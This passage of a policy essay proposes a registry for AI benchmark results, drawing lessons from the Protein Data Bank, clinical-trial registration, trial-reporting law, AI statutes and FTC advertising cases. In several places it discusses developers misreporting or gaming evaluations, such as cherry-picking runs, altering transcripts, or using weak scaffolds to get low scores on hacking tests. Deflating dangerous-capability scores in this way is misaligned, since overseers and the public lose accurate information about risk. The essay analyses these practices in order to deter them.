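Each entry also has its own code. The wwPDB's *Instructions to Journals* offers editors a model policy that requires authors to print the code in the paper, submit the full validation report and agree to release the files on publication. An editor can see at once if the code is missing. The wwPDB asks journals for two weeks' notice so that it can release the structure as close as possible to the paper's publication. It releases new entries weekly, to everyone at the same time. It publishes their protein sequences four days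 earlier, which lets researchers test prediction programs on structures that nobody outside the depositing laboratories has seen.

AI results have no shared identifiers, so the software behind *Evaluation Cards* had to infer which benchmark a name referred to and was often wrong. If a registry gave each result an identifier, a developer could print it beside the score in an announcement, and readers could use it to look up the harness, the number of runs and any dispute. Weekly releases might not suit product launches, but the registry could accept a result in confidence and publish it on launch day.

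But an AI developer doesn't need a journal, because it can announce a score on its own website and customers will read it there. Journals and conferences could require deposit for the papers they publish, but this would mostly affect academic researchers and would not cover the most commercially important scores.

### What journals achieved with clinical trials

Clinical trials are a closer parallel to AI evaluations than protein structures are, because many of the depositors sell the product they are testing. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group from about a dozen leading journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if it was registered before the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began after July 1, 2005, and older trials had to be registered by September 13 of that year.

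Researchers responded quickly. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that entries in the US government's registry rose by 73%, from 13,153 before the deadline to 22,714 after it. Because the editors had acted together, authors could not easily avoid the rule by submitting to a different leading journal.

Registration did not guarantee that the paper would match the plan. A company might register heart attacks as its main outcome, find no difference, and then report chest pain as the main outcome instead. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues looked for such switches in 323 trials published in 2008 (*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, 2009). Only 147 had a clear main outcome registered before the trial ended. In 46 of those (31%), the published outcome differed from the registered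 one. The team could tell what kind of result the change favored in 23 cases, and in 19 of these it was a statistically significant one.

The journals did little even when outsiders pointed out the problem. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and added more than five outcomes without disclosing the additions. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

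A registry of AI scores could make this comparison automatically. If a developer said in its test plan that it would report the average of five runs but then deposited the best of five, software could flag the difference before release. Medical journals had to rely on volunteers for this, partly because researchers had described the outcomes in free text.

There is some evidence that registration changes results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs or dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same decades,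 including the standard care that new treatments had to beat, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

### A US law without fines

Congress went further in 2007 and required sponsors to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. It excluded the earliest-stage drug trials. According to the online tracker *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the law effectively came into force only for trials with results due after January 2018. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science built the tracker because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance.

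*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors posted results on time for 41% of the trials and eventually for 64%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, although they usually had more to lose from a bad result. Companies tend to have staff whose job is to follow regulations.

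Compliance has since improved but is far from complete. In an internal analysis, the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the FDA did not say which years it had examined or how many of the trials involved drugs. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* cites an independent estimate of 21.5%. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that sponsors in Europe posted only 48% of results within the legal time limit.

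The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, but it must first send a preliminary notice, review the case, and issue a formal notice that gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the violation. A sponsor that still hadn't complied a year after that deadline could owe $3.65 million. But TranspariMED counts only eight warning letters under the law and no fines. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

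The letters seem to work. The campaign group UAEM found that sponsors usually complied after a formal notice. The FDA struggles to find out who has broken the law. According to TranspariMED, staff have to search each trial's files to decide whether the law covers it. In March 2026 the FDA tried an approach that takes less work and sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers.

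The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies suppress unfavorable results "far too often". *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, a post by lawyers on FDA Law Blog, replied that in their experience missing results usually come from breakdowns in process. Both explanations are plausible, and a missing result doesn't show which is right. Gaps in a registry of AI scores would be just as hard to interpret.

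The PDB's rule gets near-total compliance without fines because crystallographers must deposit their results before they can publish. The journal editors' rule on trials likewise required registration before publication. The 2007 law requires sponsors to post results only after the trial ends, when they may already have what they wanted. The best time to require a deposit for AI scores is therefore before the developer can advertise the score, release the model or sell it to a government.

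### What AI laws require

By December 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York had passed rules requiring large AI developers to report on some of their tests.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Most leading Western developers signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it does in some other way.

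California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives results | The European Commission's AI Office, in a report on each model | The public, in a report on the developer's website; a state emergency office gets summaries about risks from internal use | Much as in California, with oversight by a new state office |
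| Underlying records | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request | None | None |
| What the public sees | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, with redactions | Much as in California |
| Maximum penalty for false information | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

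Only the EU's code calls for anything like transcripts, and the five samples it specifies are too few for a consistency check. If a developer had altered 15 of 500 transcripts, a random sample of five would include none of the altered ones about 86% of the time. The developer also draws the sample. The AI Office can ask for more, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to test models itself and fine companies for misleading answers.

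The California law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that used a weak scaffold on a hacking test could probably argue that it believed the low score.

All three sets of rules deal with severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so they cover tests on which a developer may want a low score. A false score on a programming test or the coffee mug test would probably fall outside them.

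Congress was still considering federal rules in late 2026. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers of advanced systems take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and a company that deployed a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

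Anthropic has circulated a milder proposal. Under the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. If a federal law displaced California's reporting rules without replacing them, the public could have less information.

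### False scores as false advertising

Consumer protection law may be a better route for ordinary benchmark scores. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising of any product. In 2025 it took action against Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text. The settlement barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to keep that evidence.

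Workado paid no fine. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC can usually only get an order about future conduct, and breaking that order can then cost more than $50,000 per violation. The total would be small for a leading AI developer if the FTC counted one announcement as one violation, but large if it counted every customer who saw it.

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry may end without any finding against either company. If the FTC ever questioned a score, a registry entry would help it establish what the developer had claimed and when.

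### Who else has leverage

Without a new law, the strongest pressure would probably come from buyers. A government department that buys AI services could refuse to consider any score without a registry code, much as US government medical funders required crystallographers to deposit their structures. Large companies could put the same condition in their contracts. Benchmark owners could add it to their licenses, and sites that rank models could leave out unregistered scores.

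These groups would have to act together, as the medical editors did. If only one leaderboard required transcripts, a developer could quote its score from another. Buyers would also have to care more about reliable scores than about getting the newest model quickly, and many may not.

### Running and paying for a registry

The PDB's costs suggest that a registry would be affordable. In 2023 its American data center spent about $420 to take in, check and annotate each new structure, and about $10 to keep each existing one for the year. If an AI registry received 2,000 results a year and spent the same $420 on each, plus $200 per result to rerun 100 tasks, the total would be about $1.2 million a year. Long agent tests and held-back questions would increase this, perhaps severalfold, but the total would still be small for the companies involved.

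The source of the money matters more. Governments and charities fund the PDB, and depositors pay nothing. This keeps depositors from buying influence, but the American center's funding is now flat while the number of structures grows. Public money for an AI registry could also disappear after an election, and a government might pressure the registry to favor its own country's developers.

Fees from depositors would be steadier. Drug companies already pay fees, set under federal law, toward the FDA's review of their products, and they can't choose their reviewer. A registry could likewise fix its fees several years ahead and charge the same whatever the result. A few companies would supply much of the income, so the registry would also need enough savings to survive if one left in anger. A mixture of fees and public grants from several countries would be safer than either alone.

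An independent nonprofit or a group of universities could run the registry, with a government institute handling the dangerous material. Crystallographers sit on the committees that advise the PDB, which works well because they also rely on its structures. AI developers also have useful knowledge, but their interests overlap less with those of the people who read their scores. They could hold a minority of seats, perhaps a quarter, and leave the room when the committee discusses their own results or a rival's. SPEC and MLPerf give vendors much more control than this.

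### Corrections, appeals and penalties

Under the wwPDB policies, a PDB depositor who corrects an atomic model keeps the same code, and the archive adds a new version, but a depositor who changes the experimental data has to make a new deposit under a new code. An AI registry could treat a corrected average as a new version of the same result and new transcripts as a new result, so that a developer couldn't quietly replace a bad run with a better one.

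The PDB also lets researchers deposit a new model based on another group's data if they have described the work in a peer-reviewed paper. An AI registry could do the same for outsiders who regrade a developer's answers. Its staff could review the new grades and link them to the original entry.

A developer accused of misreporting needs a fair chance to reply. A company facing an FDA fine over trial reporting can pay it or contest the complaint within 30 days, and a company that contests it is entitled to a hearing, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2020) explains. The registry could follow a similar timetable:

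- On the first day, it sends the developer the evidence and marks the entry "under review".
- The developer has 30 days to answer, hand over missing records or agree to a rerun.
- Staff who did not make the original complaint reach a decision and publish their reasons.
- The developer can appeal once, to a panel with no members from AI companies.

The registry could correct an honest mistake without penalizing the developer. For a false record, it could withdraw the right to call a score "registered", refuse the developer's deposits for a year, or send the evidence to a regulator. It could not impose large fines unless a law or contract allowed it. In medicine, losing a grant can matter as much as a fine, and US funders can withhold grants from researchers who don't report their trials.

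### Objections from developers

Developers will say that transcripts contain trade secrets. Crystallographers similarly feared that a deposit would prompt competitors to hurry, so the PDB let them hide a protein's sequence until release. About two thirds of those with entries awaiting release in 2013 did so, according to Joosten and colleagues. An AI registry could keep transcripts private for longer, provided it published their fingerprints. California's law also has a useful rule that a developer who redacts a published document must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

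Security is a harder problem because a single archive of transcripts about hacking and biological weapons would attract thieves, and a registry with a small budget might not be able to protect it. Developers could instead keep those files on their own premises, deposit the fingerprints, and let cleared government staff read the files there. The developer would keep physical control of the evidence but could not alter a file without changing its fingerprint.

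Depositing would be easiest for the largest companies, since a harness can save and upload transcripts automatically. A university group with a small open model might struggle more with fees and paperwork. For groups with little at stake, the registry could waive its fees and accept simpler records.

A deposit requirement should also make it obvious who has to deposit, which the US trial law failed to do. A rule covering every score that a company uses in advertising would be simple to apply, because anyone can see the advertisement. But it would miss the scores a company prefers not to mention, including high scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. To cover those, a law would have to name the tests and require a result for each one before release. If it only required companies to deposit results from the tests they chose to run, a company could avoid depositing a result by not running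 the test.
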